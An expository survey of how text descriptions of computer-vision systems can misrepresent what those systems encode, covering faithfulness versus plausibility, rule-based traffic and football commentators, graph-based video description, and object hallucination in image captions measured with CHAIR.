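# Text descriptions as a way to see what a visual system represents, and where the translation misleads

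## What a text description of a scene can and cannot show about the system behind it

A computer vision system takes in a photograph, a video or sensor readings and produces an output such as a label, an answer to a question or a steering command. In between, it computes numbers, often millions for a single picture, that nobody can read directly. Researchers have therefore built many methods that produce sentences instead. Some programs generate sentences from a list of tracked objects, some neural networks learn to write captions or reasons for a decision, and more recent tools turn a network's internal state into a paragraph.

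People may read a description such as "a dog on a beach" as a claim about the scene, which they can check by looking for the dog. They may also read it as a claim that the system registered the dog internally and that this affected what the system did next. Either claim can be true when the other is false, and much of the trouble with these methods comes from checking the claim about the scene and then believing the one about the system.

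Hans-Hellmut Nagel, a computer scientist at Karlsruhe, worked for some thirty years on a system that describes road traffic in video. In *Steps toward a Cognitive Vision System*, Nagel (2004) explicitly proposed that a program "understands" its video to the extent that human judges find its text acceptable. This criterion is attractive because it comes in degrees and anyone who can watch the video can apply it. It also suited Nagel's own system fairly well, because rules computed the sentences from a stored record of vehicles and their movements, and a badly wrong record would probably not have produced acceptable text. But a network that has learned from a large amount of human prose can produce acceptable sentences in other ways.

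### From the scene to the reader

The scene is whatever objects and events are in front of the system. The system encodes them in an internal state called its representation. In a program like Nagel's, the representation is a list of facts. In a neural network, it consists of activations. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and position for one input. A feature is a property of the input, such as pale ground or a pointed ear, that a representation encodes and later computation can use. A translator then turns the representation into text for a reader. The translator may be hand-written rules, a captioning network or a language model.

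Each step can remove content or add it. The camera crops the scene, and the network discards most of what the camera delivers. Anything the network adds at this stage is an error. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several sciences use the word "representation", gives an example of such an error in the brain, where an object that merely resembles a face sets off the same activity in one area as a real face would.

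Information lost in translation is easy to overlook because the text reads smoothly without it. Gerber and Nagel, in *(Mis?)-Using DRT for Generation of Natural Language Text from Image Sequences*, describe a version of the traffic system in which every stored fact has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, but the sentences present all facts as true. The text would describe a car placed in the turning lane with a certainty of 0.6 in the same way as one placed there with a certainty of 1. A language model used as the translator can also add details that the system does not represent. Because it has learned how descriptions usually go, it may mention a sea behind the dog on the beach when nothing in the activation corresponds to one.

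People read a good deal into a text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people understand the reasoning that some language models write out before answering. For a given sentence, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time, had the model continue from there, and noted which deletions changed the sentence. Then 80 people tried to pick, out of four earlier sentences, the one that mattered. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In a problem about a runner's sprints, the line "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the earlier line that gave the distance, which a reader would expect to matter. The problems were school arithmetic without pictures, but there is little reason to think that readers do better when the text describes a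 photograph.

### The wolf, the husky and the snow

Errors along this chain are hard to study because the experimenter seldom knows what the system used. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, avoided this problem by deliberately training a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that yields a probability, on the activations these photographs produced in an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

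They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. With only the pictures and these one-word descriptions to go on, 10 students, more than a third, trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Next the students saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method from the same paper that masks patches of an image and estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. This time 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 named the snow. The group was small, and the explanations were highlighted patches, not sentences.

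### True, faithful and plausible

A text is true to the scene if its claims about the scene are correct. The usual source for the terms "plausible" and "faithful" is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

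For visual systems, "faithful" needs a slightly broader meaning that covers both text that reports what the system represents and text that reports what it used. A system can represent information without using it. Activations from an early layer of Inception very probably carry information about the colour of an animal's coat, and someone could train a program to read the colour from them, but the wolf classifier's answers did not depend on it. Philosophers have a stricter notion of representation that excludes such unused information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three criteria from the philosopher Harding: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

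Suppose the wolf classifier receives a photograph of a grey husky lying on pale sand, with its mouth closed and no snow in the scene. If it followed the pattern that Ribeiro and colleagues observed, it would answer "Wolf". A translator might produce any of the four sentences below. We call a sentence "faithful" if it names something the answer depended on.

| | Faithful to the classifier | Unfaithful to the classifier |
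|---|---|---|
| **True to the scene** | "The ground at the bottom of the picture is pale." | "The animal has a grey coat." |
| **False to the scene** | "There is snow on the ground." | "The animal is baring its teeth." |

The table has no column for plausibility because any of the four can seem plausible. A reader who knows only that the answer was "Wolf" may well find the bared teeth the most plausible reason and the pale ground the least.

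The snow sentence is more useful to an investigator than the other three, though anyone grading captions would mark it as a mistake. A true sentence could always have come either from the classifier's internal state or from the translator's inference from the picture and general knowledge of pictures. The picture shows a sandy beach, so the snow did not come from it. If tests confirm that the snow came from the classifier and was not invented by the translator, it also explains the wrong answer, predicts further ones (huskies on concrete, wolves on grass) and gives a reason to suspect the training photographs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar argument about a network that almost computes whether two inputs are the same. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents certain different inputs as the same, and perhaps that this helps to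 explain the wrong label.

The snow sentence may not be faithful. The classifier might represent brightness along the bottom edge, and do so correctly, while "snow" is only the translator's word for it. *Use and usability* holds that we can speak of misrepresentation only after assuming either what task a state serves or what format later stages can use. The training photographs support "snow", since snow was what set the wolves apart, and the behaviour on light backgrounds supports "brightness". Both readings predict "Wolf" for the husky on sand, but they would predict different things for a picture of snow in deep shadow. *Representation in large language models* (2025) goes further and drops misrepresentation from its own list of criteria, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That seems right as far as it goes, since "snow" explains the error only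 together with the fact that this classifier turns snow into "Wolf".

### Why acceptance by readers is weak evidence

Nagel's judges have the video and the text but not the representation, so they can judge only whether the text is true to the scene and whether it convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against scoring explanations by how well they match ones that people have written, because these record what the model should have done. A zoologist's account of the wolf pictures would mention muzzles and legs, so the faithful explanation, that the model relied on snow, would score badly against it.

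Asking whether the text is useful does not help much either. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, and a fictional case in Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. An explanation tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though none of the highlights has anything to do with how the model reached its output.

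The strongest evidence against the acceptance criterion comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in prose. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave 200 questions about images, but not the images themselves, to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, and nothing in these descriptions distinguished them from descriptions of real images. Across six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations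 were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. By Nagel's criterion, judges would have to credit this model with understanding X-rays.

These results show that we cannot infer from the quality of a model's prose that it was describing an actual image. They do not show that models ignore images when they have them, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. The questions in public tests are full of cues, and a model may rely on those cues in a test but use the pixels elsewhere.

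*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) did find that plausibility and faithfulness rose together across a set of language models, and that larger models tended to write better explanations. The sample was small, though, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. Even a firm correlation would be a reason to prefer one model to another, but it wouldn't show whether any particular sentence is faithful.

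### Three kinds of check

A person or a program can compare the text with the image, or with descriptions of the image that people have written. This can detect omissions and hallucinations, which are claims about things that are not in the scene. Captioning networks, for instance, sometimes name absent objects. The comparison cannot detect unfaithfulness, because it checks the text only against the scene. For the husky on sand, it accepts the grey coat and rejects the snow because only the coat is in the scene.

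A round-trip check tries to rebuild a representation from its text description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to the activations of language models. A language model called the verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor turns the words back into an activation. The score, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original. A poor score can reveal that the text left out something that was in the representation, which comparing the text with the scene would not show.

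A good score means that the text contains enough to regenerate the activation, which it can do without being correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) studied verbalizers and reconstructors in an artificial setting where the truth was known, and found that pairs trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording. If such a pair were attached to the wolf classifier, "baring its teeth" could come to stand for pale ground and score very well. Mentioning the grey coat would also raise the score if the activation encodes it, even though the classifier's answer does not depend on it. Strange wording does not prove that the verbalizer has failed. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a verbalizer that describes a text about dogs when the input is a baking recipe, and calls the description "implausible" rather than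 "false" because it might conceivably describe the underlying computation.

An intervention test changes the input, the text or the internal state and checks whether the rest changes as the description predicts. If snow was the reason for "Wolf", replacing the snow with grass should produce "Husky", and dyeing the coat brown should leave the answer unchanged. Of the three checks, this one tests most directly what the system used. The crudest version removes the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the same model's answer without the image, because the output alone is not enough to tell whether the image played any part. A subtler version substitutes a different real image of the right kind. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training stopped models from describing blank images, and that the remaining failures occurred with such substitutes.

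Interventions can also mislead. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was missing without any mention of it, so the wording of the test affects the result. An intervention can miss a dependence if the information it removes also appears elsewhere. In the sprint problem, the question already gave the distance, which may be why deleting the line that repeated it changed nothing.

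The snow example has a further difficulty, because removing part of a picture means filling the gap with something else. LIME fills a masked patch with the patch's own average colour, and Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, pointed out that snow filled this way still looks like snow. They took a husky picture and a standard Inception network, masked everything except one patch, and got "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 77%, against 83% for the whole picture. When they filled the same area with black, the probability fell to 9%. They therefore doubted the importance that LIME had assigned to the snow. The original finding survives, because it concerned a different network, the deliberately bad classifier of 2016, whose reliance on snow also showed in its answers to 60 unmasked photographs. But filling snow with its average colour is a poor way to test whether snow matters. Filling it with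 grass would be better, though that would add grass as well as remove snow.

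## Sentences computed from an explicit record of objects and events

Some older systems keep a list of objects and events, in symbols their programmers chose, and use fixed rules to turn its entries into sentences. Anyone who doubts a sentence can trace it to an entry, and then to the measurements behind that entry. The descriptions still go wrong, but people can usually find out where. With the wolf classifier, people have to mask or replace parts of a picture because they cannot look up why it answered "Wolf".

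### From coordinates to a German sentence

Bernd Neumann and Hans-Joachim Novak developed NAOS at the University of Hamburg in the mid-1980s to describe cars and pedestrians moving through the streets near their department. NAOS starts from a "geometric scene description", a record that lists the visible objects at each moment with their class, colour, shape, position and orientation. The university's lecture slides *Historical Examples for High-level Vision* include part of such a record for a car called VW2. The car's x-coordinate falls from 779 at time 0 to 753 at time 1 and 544 at time 9, while its y-coordinate hardly changes, so the car is moving in a nearly straight line at about 26 units per step.

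An event model defines a verb by conditions that the objects' recorded positions must meet. For "overtake", both objects must move throughout. The first must be behind the second and approaching it, then beside it, then in front of it and moving away. Novak, in *Generating a Coherent Text Describing a Traffic Scene*, reports models for about 35 motion verbs and a handful of prepositions. The program matches all of them against the record and stores every match with its time. For "drive", it stores only a start and an end, because a car that drives for a minute also drives during every second of it. "Overtake" needs a range of possible starts and a range of possible ends, because part of an overtaking manoeuvre doesn't count as overtaking. In Novak's example, a BMW begins to overtake between times 10 and 12 and finishes between 12 and 32.

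This yields far more events than a reader would want described. NAOS reduces the number with a hierarchy in which specific verbs imply more general ones. For example, "overtake" implies verbs such as "pass", "approach", "recede", "drive" and "move". For each object and each moment, the program keeps only the most specific event. When two are equally specific, it generally prefers the longer one.

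In Novak's example, a pedestrian, PERSON1, appears in a scene that runs from time 0 to time 40. The program has found three events: the pedestrian moves from 0 to 40, walks from 0 to 40, and recedes from the computer science department from 20 to 40.

| Time | Events that hold | Event that NAOS keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | move, walk | walk |
| 20–40 | move, walk, recede | recede |

NAOS selects "walk" over "move" because walking implies moving. At time 20 it switches to "recede", which it ranks as more specific than "walk". The pedestrian's list therefore has two entries, walking and then receding.

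Next the program chooses phrases of place based on the type of verb and whether the event begins and ends within the scene. The pedestrian is already walking at time 0 and still walking at time 40, so the record doesn't show where the walk began or ended. NAOS therefore gives a direction and a location rather than a starting point and a destination. A yellow VW starts and stops within the scene, so NAOS describes it as driving from the old post office to the traffic light. A separate program, SUTRA, then produces a German sentence with the right endings. In Novak's English translation, the tall pedestrian walks towards Dammtor on the southern sidewalk, and the text continues: "In the meantime he recedes from the department of computer science."

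The phrase "in the meantime" comes from a rule that compares the full times of the two events. The receding (20–40) falls within the walking (0–40), and the phrase is correct because the pedestrian never stops walking. But the text omits that the receding began only halfway through, so a hearer could easily picture the pedestrian moving away from the building from the start. The record still contains this timing, as well as the speed, the exact path and the distance from the building, which the text also omits.

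Novak did not regard such losses as a defect of NAOS, and agreed with the psychologist David Olson that putting a visual event into words always loses information. For example, the phrase "in front of the department of computer science" covers a whole region, but the car it described was at one point in that region. Novak's definitions of truth and novelty build on this idea. Let S be the set of situations that fit what the hearer has been told so far. A sentence is true if the situation that actually occurred is among those it allows, and new if it makes S smaller. In practice, no description shrinks S to a single situation, so a text can be true and still leave out nearly everything. Even "something moved" would nearly always be true, which is why NAOS looks for the most specific verb. From "overtakes", a hearer can work out that the BMW was behind the VW, then beside it, then in front.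 "Drives" would give none of that, and neither verb gives the distances or the times.

The same definitions suggested a way to plan a text. If speaker and hearer connect words to scenes in the same way, the program can run its steps backwards from a planned sentence to work out what the hearer would picture, then add a phrase if the picture is too vague. NAOS did only part of this. It kept a record of what it had already told the hearer, so it dropped the sentence "The black BMW drives" when the direction and street it had mentioned earlier still applied. But it used fixed rules about phrases of place instead of constructing the hearer's picture, and the Hamburg slides describe the standard plan as having "no explicit hearer simulation".

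NAOS did not have to interpret images either. Gerber and Nagel point out that its descriptions rested exclusively on synthetic trajectories. The University of Lübeck's *NAOS* page lists an editor in which users could lay out a scene and its moving agents by hand. The record was thus the scene itself, so any sentence that was true of the record was also true of the scene.

### Commentary for a listener who cannot see the pitch

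SOCCER was part of VITRA ("Visual Translator"), a project in Saarbrücken that worked with a vision group in Karlsruhe. It was designed to comment on a football match during play, for a listener who knew the pitch but could not see it. It therefore could not use the NAOS approach of waiting for the scene to end before picking the best verb. Herzog, Sung and colleagues (1989) explain in *Incremental Natural Language Description of Dynamic Imagery* that SOCCER follows each event through stages. A "ball-transfer" is triggered when a player stops having the ball and the ball is free. It proceeds while the ball rolls and stops when a teammate has the ball. The program can start with "Müller passes the ball", wait until it identifies the recipient, and finish with "to the striker".

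SOCCER never has time to mention every event, so it ranks them by complexity, frequency, recency, and whether they have just finished. It also leaves out what the listener can infer, so after reporting a pass to Brandt, it does not add that Brandt has the ball.

The verb "pass" can add information as well as leave it out. André, Herzog and Rist (1998), in *Generating Multimedia Presentations for RoboCup Soccer Games*, give the full event model, in which one player has the ball, the ball moves freely, and then another player on the same team has it. A ball that bounces off a defender's shin and rolls to a teammate also fits this model, even though it isn't a deliberate pass. The first version of SOCCER could not have used the player's leg to tell the two apart, because it represented each player as a single point. The description also starts before the event is complete, so if an opponent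 intercepts the ball, the listener has already heard "Müller passes the ball" even though no ball-transfer took place.

The project also included a listener model, ANTLIMA, which developed an idea left unfinished in NAOS. From a planned description, it built the picture that a listener would probably form. Suppose the planned description is that Brandt is "in the penalty area", and ANTLIMA puts him in the middle of it while the record has him at the left edge. The text planner could then add "on the left" before producing the sentence. This is a round-trip check that compares positions on a pitch instead of activations. ANTLIMA could build the picture, but using it to correct the text planner was still an aim.

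Other parts of the system were also less complete than its fluent commentary on Munk, Brandt and the goalkeeper Binkelmann suggests. The Karlsruhe program tracked players in more than 1,000 frames of a real match, and the event recognition and German text generation worked. But people manually filled gaps in the tracks, assigned the tracks to known players and the ball, and entered the data for the pitch, so the commentary was not evidence that a computer had followed the match unaided. Herzog and colleagues add that the program could not yet recognize coordinated movements such as an attack by a whole team, and that real-time operation was a long-term goal.

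André and colleagues describe the geometric scene description as, in principle, complete enough to reconstruct the original images, but a record of moving points on a hand-drawn pitch has far too little detail for that. The successor they planned, Rocco, avoided this problem by commenting on simulated robot football, where the simulator supplies every position directly.

### Nagel's traffic system

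Nagel's group in Karlsruhe, which tested understanding by whether people accept the text, worked from real video. Its program detects vehicles and tracks them by fitting three-dimensional models to the images. It then converts the tracks into statements that a logic program can use. Gerber and Nagel (2008) write in *Representation of occurrences for road vehicle traffic* that the resulting facts can be read as verb phrases. In *Incremental recognition of traffic situations from video image sequences*, Haag and Nagel (2000) say they use logic at this step because it lets people analyse the path from raw video to concepts in depth.

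The formalism is called fuzzy metric-temporal Horn logic. "Horn" refers to rules that draw one conclusion from a list of conditions. "Metric-temporal" means that facts hold over measured stretches of time, here counted in video half-frames of 20 milliseconds. "Fuzzy" means that a fact can hold to a degree. To use made-up numbers, a car at 20 km/h might count as "slow" to degree 0.6 and as "normal" to degree 0.4. As the car speeds up, the first degree gradually falls and the second rises, whereas a strict cutoff at 20 km/h would label a car at 19 km/h "slow" and one at 21 km/h "normal". The sentences leave the degrees out, so this benefit is limited to the record.

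The system uses situation graphs to get from single movements to whole activities. Each node combines a state with an action expected in that state, and links lead to the situations that may come next. The graph for getting petrol has three nodes: driving to the pump, filling up and leaving. A vehicle counts as filling up if it is at a filling place with zero velocity and remains standing. At each half-frame, the program looks for the most specialized node that fits the facts, much as NAOS looks for the most specific verb.

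The program also infers intentions from the graph. If a vehicle has completed part of a path, the program treats the possible continuation as what the driver wants. In one of the texts that Gerber and Nagel reproduce, a car "wanted to get to the free dispensing pump". That sentence is based on a link a programmer had drawn in advance between two nodes, not on any measurement of the driver.

### Where a traceable sentence goes wrong

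The filling station example also shows that a text can match its record and still be wrong about what happened on the street. According to the text, the car remained standing in order to take in petrol. The vision program tracked rigid vehicles and could not detect anyone refuelling, which would have required analysing a moving human body. The programmers had built in the assumption that a car standing at a pump for a while is getting petrol. In the record, the car stands still from half-frame 105 to half-frame 1164, or about 21 seconds, which is very little time for a driver to get out, fill up and get back in. The driver may have taken a little petrol, but the program would have produced the same sentence if the driver had stopped for another reason, such as to read a map.

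The error here, if it was one, is in the length of time that the activity's rule counts as "a while". Every event model contains thresholds like this, such as how close objects must be to count as "near" or how slow a car must be to count as stopped. A bad threshold produces wrong events even from perfect tracks. Fuzzy degrees make the boundary gradual, but they do not correct a threshold that is set wrong.

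Tracking errors occur earlier and can have less obvious effects. If the tracker swaps two cars, the text may attribute a turn to the wrong one, which anyone watching the video would notice. If the tracker misses a car, the record has no entry for it, and an ordinary description just leaves it out. But the Karlsruhe program also wrote sentences such as "No vehicle turned right from Kriegsstrasse into Karl-Friedrich-Strasse". It can infer this only from the absence of such a turn in the record, so the sentence is false if the tracker missed a car that made the turn.

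Selection can mislead even when every entry is correct. At the filling station, the car drives slowly from half-frame 1165 to 1366, about four seconds. The record places it on the lower filling lane for most of that time. It is on the upper lane only from 1341 to 1353, about a quarter of a second, because the end of its path overlaps that lane. But the text reads "it slowly drove on the upper filling lane". Each part of the sentence matches an entry, and the two entries do overlap in time, but the reader gets the wrong idea of where the car went. The same record has the car taking in petrol until half-frame 1222, more than a second after it starts to move. The text joins these two events with "After that", so the reader can't tell that they overlap.

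Vague words can mislead a hearer even when the record, the rules and the selection are all correct. Novak's method assumes that the hearer connects words to scenes in the same way as the program. If the program uses "near" for anything within 20 metres and the hearer takes it to mean within 5, the hearer can put the car in the wrong place. "Most vehicles" and "a few vehicles" in the Karlsruhe text can be misread in the same way, because the text doesn't give the counts.

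These texts are faithful by construction, in the sense that each statement comes from stored facts through known rules. The example of the filling lane shows that this guarantee is weaker for combinations of facts than for single ones. It also covers only whether the text matches the record, not whether the record matches the tracker's source images or the street itself. The great advantage is that people who have the video, the record and the rules, and not just the text, can locate a fault. They can lay the tracks over the video, compare the threshold with how people use the verb, or check the sentence against the record's entries.

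### An event graph rewritten by a language model

The old systems needed a hand-made model for every verb and produced stiff sentences. Masala and Leordeanu (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot & Explainable Video Description by Reasoning over Graphs of Events*, keep the explicit record but use neural networks to build it from video and to write text from it. Their record is a graph of events in space and time. Each node is an event with its actors, any objects, its place, and its start and end frames. Links mark events that follow each other, happen at the same time or happen close together.

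To build the graph, one network detects actions and others find objects, outline them and estimate their depth. The program lists every object that is close to a person in both image position and depth as something the person may be using. It discards actions with a confidence below 0.75, keeps at most two per frame, and drops any that appear in fewer than 5 of 11 neighbouring frames. These thresholds determine which events are recorded, as event models did in NAOS, but they filter the output of a trained network, whose criteria for an action cannot be looked up as an event model could.

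The tracker often loses people for a few frames and then treats them as new. The program therefore merges two identities if they are close in time and overlap enough. For people who leave the picture and return, it compares the colours within their outlines. Masala and Leordeanu set the cut-off for this comparison using about 2,500 pairs of images of the same person and 143,000 pairs of different people, as described in *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (2025), a longer account of the method. Colour works well within a short clip because people rarely change clothes. But two pupils in the same school uniform could easily become one person in the graph, and the text would then attribute both pupils' actions to that person.

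Up to this point, the method is a modern version of the older approach, with the same kinds of error, but the last step is different. A simple grammar turns the graph into a rough text, which Masala and Leordeanu call a proto-language, and a language model that never sees the video rewrites it. In the rough text for one classroom example, a person "carries or holds" something, followed by a list of nine possible objects, including a laptop, a book, a chair and the floor. A second person also carries or holds something, and that list includes the laptop and the book too. In the final description, the first person holds a book and the second a laptop. The language model made that choice, because the graph doesn't specify which object each person held. A reader who traces "book" back to the graph finds only that a book was nearby.

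The model's instructions also allow it to name an object that is not on the list, replace an action with one that fits better, or delete an action. They include the line "The text should be plausible and should not contain unrealistic information." In one of the examples in the instructions, a person is sitting, the possible objects are a clock, a bed and a laptop, and the correct answer is the bed. That choice is nearly always right, but the text would also say "bed" if the person had actually sat on the laptop.

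This freedom can be useful because object detectors make silly mistakes, and a language model can correct some of them by drawing on patterns such as people closing doors more often than floors. Such corrections make the text truer to the scene but less faithful to the graph. The model can also replace a correct but unusual observation with a common one, and readers can't tell from the finished sentence which has happened. Logging every object and action that the model changed would restore much of the traceability with little extra work.

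The published scores do not show how often this happens, because none of the comparisons involves the graph. On 489 videos of people in a school-like setting, the graph method averaged 15.05 across seven measures of similarity to human descriptions, narrowly ahead of the next best method at 14.88. Across five collections of videos it averaged 11.63, well behind the 16.04 of VidIL, which gives a language model captions and other descriptions of a few sampled frames. However, GPT-4o wrote the reference descriptions for four of those collections. Masala and Leordeanu also found that VidIL invented a lot. It described people alone in a classroom as teachers with attentive students, always six of them.

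The fixed vocabulary still causes losses of the kind Novak described. The action detector recognizes only a limited set of actions, so a person mopping the floor may be described as holding an object while walking around. That description is true and can be traced to the graph, but it leaves out the mopping. In their longer account, Masala and Leordeanu also use the finished descriptions to train networks that generate text directly from video. Those networks can learn the graph method's vocabulary and mistakes, but they have no graph to which a sentence can be traced.

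## Learned captions and the objects they invent or leave out

A captioning network learns to write captions from many pictures that people have captioned. Unlike NAOS, it keeps no record where anyone could look up a chair that its caption mentions, so researchers have mostly measured such networks' errors by comparing captions with pictures.

### How a network writes a caption

An image encoder turns the picture into activations, and a decoder then writes the caption one word at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary from the image and the words so far. It adds a likely word to the caption and repeats the process with the longer text. In the captioners of the late 2010s, the decoder was a small network trained on captions. In LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model used in many studies of caption errors, it is a complete language model.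 A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*).

The decoder uses both the image and the caption so far to choose the next word, so the caption can outweigh the image. Suppose a picture shows a vase on a table beside a window, with no chair, and the caption so far is "A vase on a table next to a". In this simplified example, the decoder chooses among three words by multiplying each word's probability based on the image by its probability based on the text, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The numbers are made up, and a real decoder combines the two sources less neatly.

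| Next word | From the image | From the words so far | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| window | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| lamp | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The image favours "window" over "chair" by six to one, but the text favours "chair" by eight to one, because captions that mention a table often go on to mention a chair. The decoder therefore writes "chair". If the caption had begun "A vase next to a", the text might have given 0.4 to "chair" and 0.3 to each of the others, and the decoder would have written "window", with a probability of 0.58. Researchers call such expectations about which words go together a language prior.

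### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the measure that most later research builds on, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions. CHAIR per object is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned. CHAIR per sentence is the number of captions with at least one hallucinated object divided by the number of all captions. Here are three invented captions:

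| Caption | Objects mentioned | Not in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "A cat on a bed next to a laptop" | 3 | laptop |
| "A man riding a bicycle" | 2 | none |
| "A dog on a chair under an umbrella" | 3 | chair, umbrella |

Three of the eight objects are hallucinated, so CHAIR per object is 37.5%. Two of the three captions contain a hallucination, so CHAIR per sentence is 67%. The first and third captions count equally in the per-sentence figure, although the third has twice as many errors.

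To compute this automatically, Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked every object from 80 categories. A list of synonyms maps words to categories, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if either the markings or the human captions include it. Using only one of these sources would count some correct captions as errors, because MSCOCO has a category for dining tables but not for coffee tables, and people don't mention everything they see in their captions.

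The captioners of the time named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. Furniture made up 20–50% of the hallucinated objects, and nearly every captioner invented dining tables most often, frequently after the word "sitting". The captions averaged nine words and the hallucinated object was, on average, the sixth, so earlier words could have suggested it.

To find out whether captioners name absent objects because they misread the image or because they follow common word patterns, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two networks. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the previous words alone. For each hallucinated word, they recorded the probability that the image network gave it and how high the language network ranked it. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. The language network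 ranked "fork" first, while the image network's top guesses were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

They then took TopDown, a leading captioner, and removed its components step by step. The full version hallucinated in 10.8% of captions, and versions that received no information about where things were in the picture did so in up to 25.7%. Versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language network's guesses, while those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image network's. During training, one captioner's errors also shifted from resembling the language network's to resembling the image network's, which suggests that it learned fluent phrasing before it learned to use the picture. This pattern is better evidence for language priors than any single invented fork, because forks accompany plates in photographs as well as in sentences, and a captioner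 could have mistaken a smudge beside the plate for a fork.

### Why training for better scores produced more inventions

In 2018, researchers mostly graded captions by comparing them with captions people had written for the same picture. CIDEr, a standard measure, rewards shared words and phrases. For a picture of a woman on the phone, one captioning model produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and scored 0.87, although there was no bench. Another model, TopDown, produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0.54. The longer caption probably gained more from matching phrases about sitting than it lost through one wrong noun.

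This mattered because many developers trained their captioners to raise their CIDEr scores. With this training, TopDown's score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues tested five captioners with and without the training, and three hallucinated more with it. The training would encourage guessing if naming a probable object often produces a match and a wrong guess lowers the score only a little.

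Captioners first trained on millions of pictures and texts from the web did somewhat better, but Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, still found hallucinated objects in about 10% of the captions these systems wrote. CIDEr training increased hallucination most on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, where it raised one captioner's score from 83.1 to 87.5 but also raised the share of its captions with hallucinated objects from 21.2% to 32.1%. This captioner had correctly described a green bin with a face painted on it before the training, but afterwards it wrote "A green waste container with a picture of a dog on it".

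Vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 write whole paragraphs, which gives the text already written more chance to outweigh the picture in determining the next words. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 pictures, then asked it whether each object it had named was in the picture. It answered no about 10% of the time, and these answers usually matched the results of separate object detectors. The model could evidently use the picture to rule out these objects, even though it had just described them.

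They also fed one of the model's captions back to it without the picture, and found that the probabilities of many words hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had written the earlier words with the picture available, so those words already carried information about it. After "a man riding a", for example, a reader can expect a vehicle or an animal without seeing the picture.

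### What CHAIR cannot count

Suppose a picture shows a man beside a parked blue car, and the caption is "Two red cars drive past a man". The number, colour and event are all wrong, but CHAIR counts no errors because the picture does contain a car and a person. An invented violin would not count either, because violins are not among the 80 categories. The caption "A man" also gets a perfect score although it omits the car, so a captioner could improve its CHAIR score just by writing less.

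Later studies also cover attributes, relations and events. Objects in captions remain a popular test because, as *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, they have the clearest correct answers.

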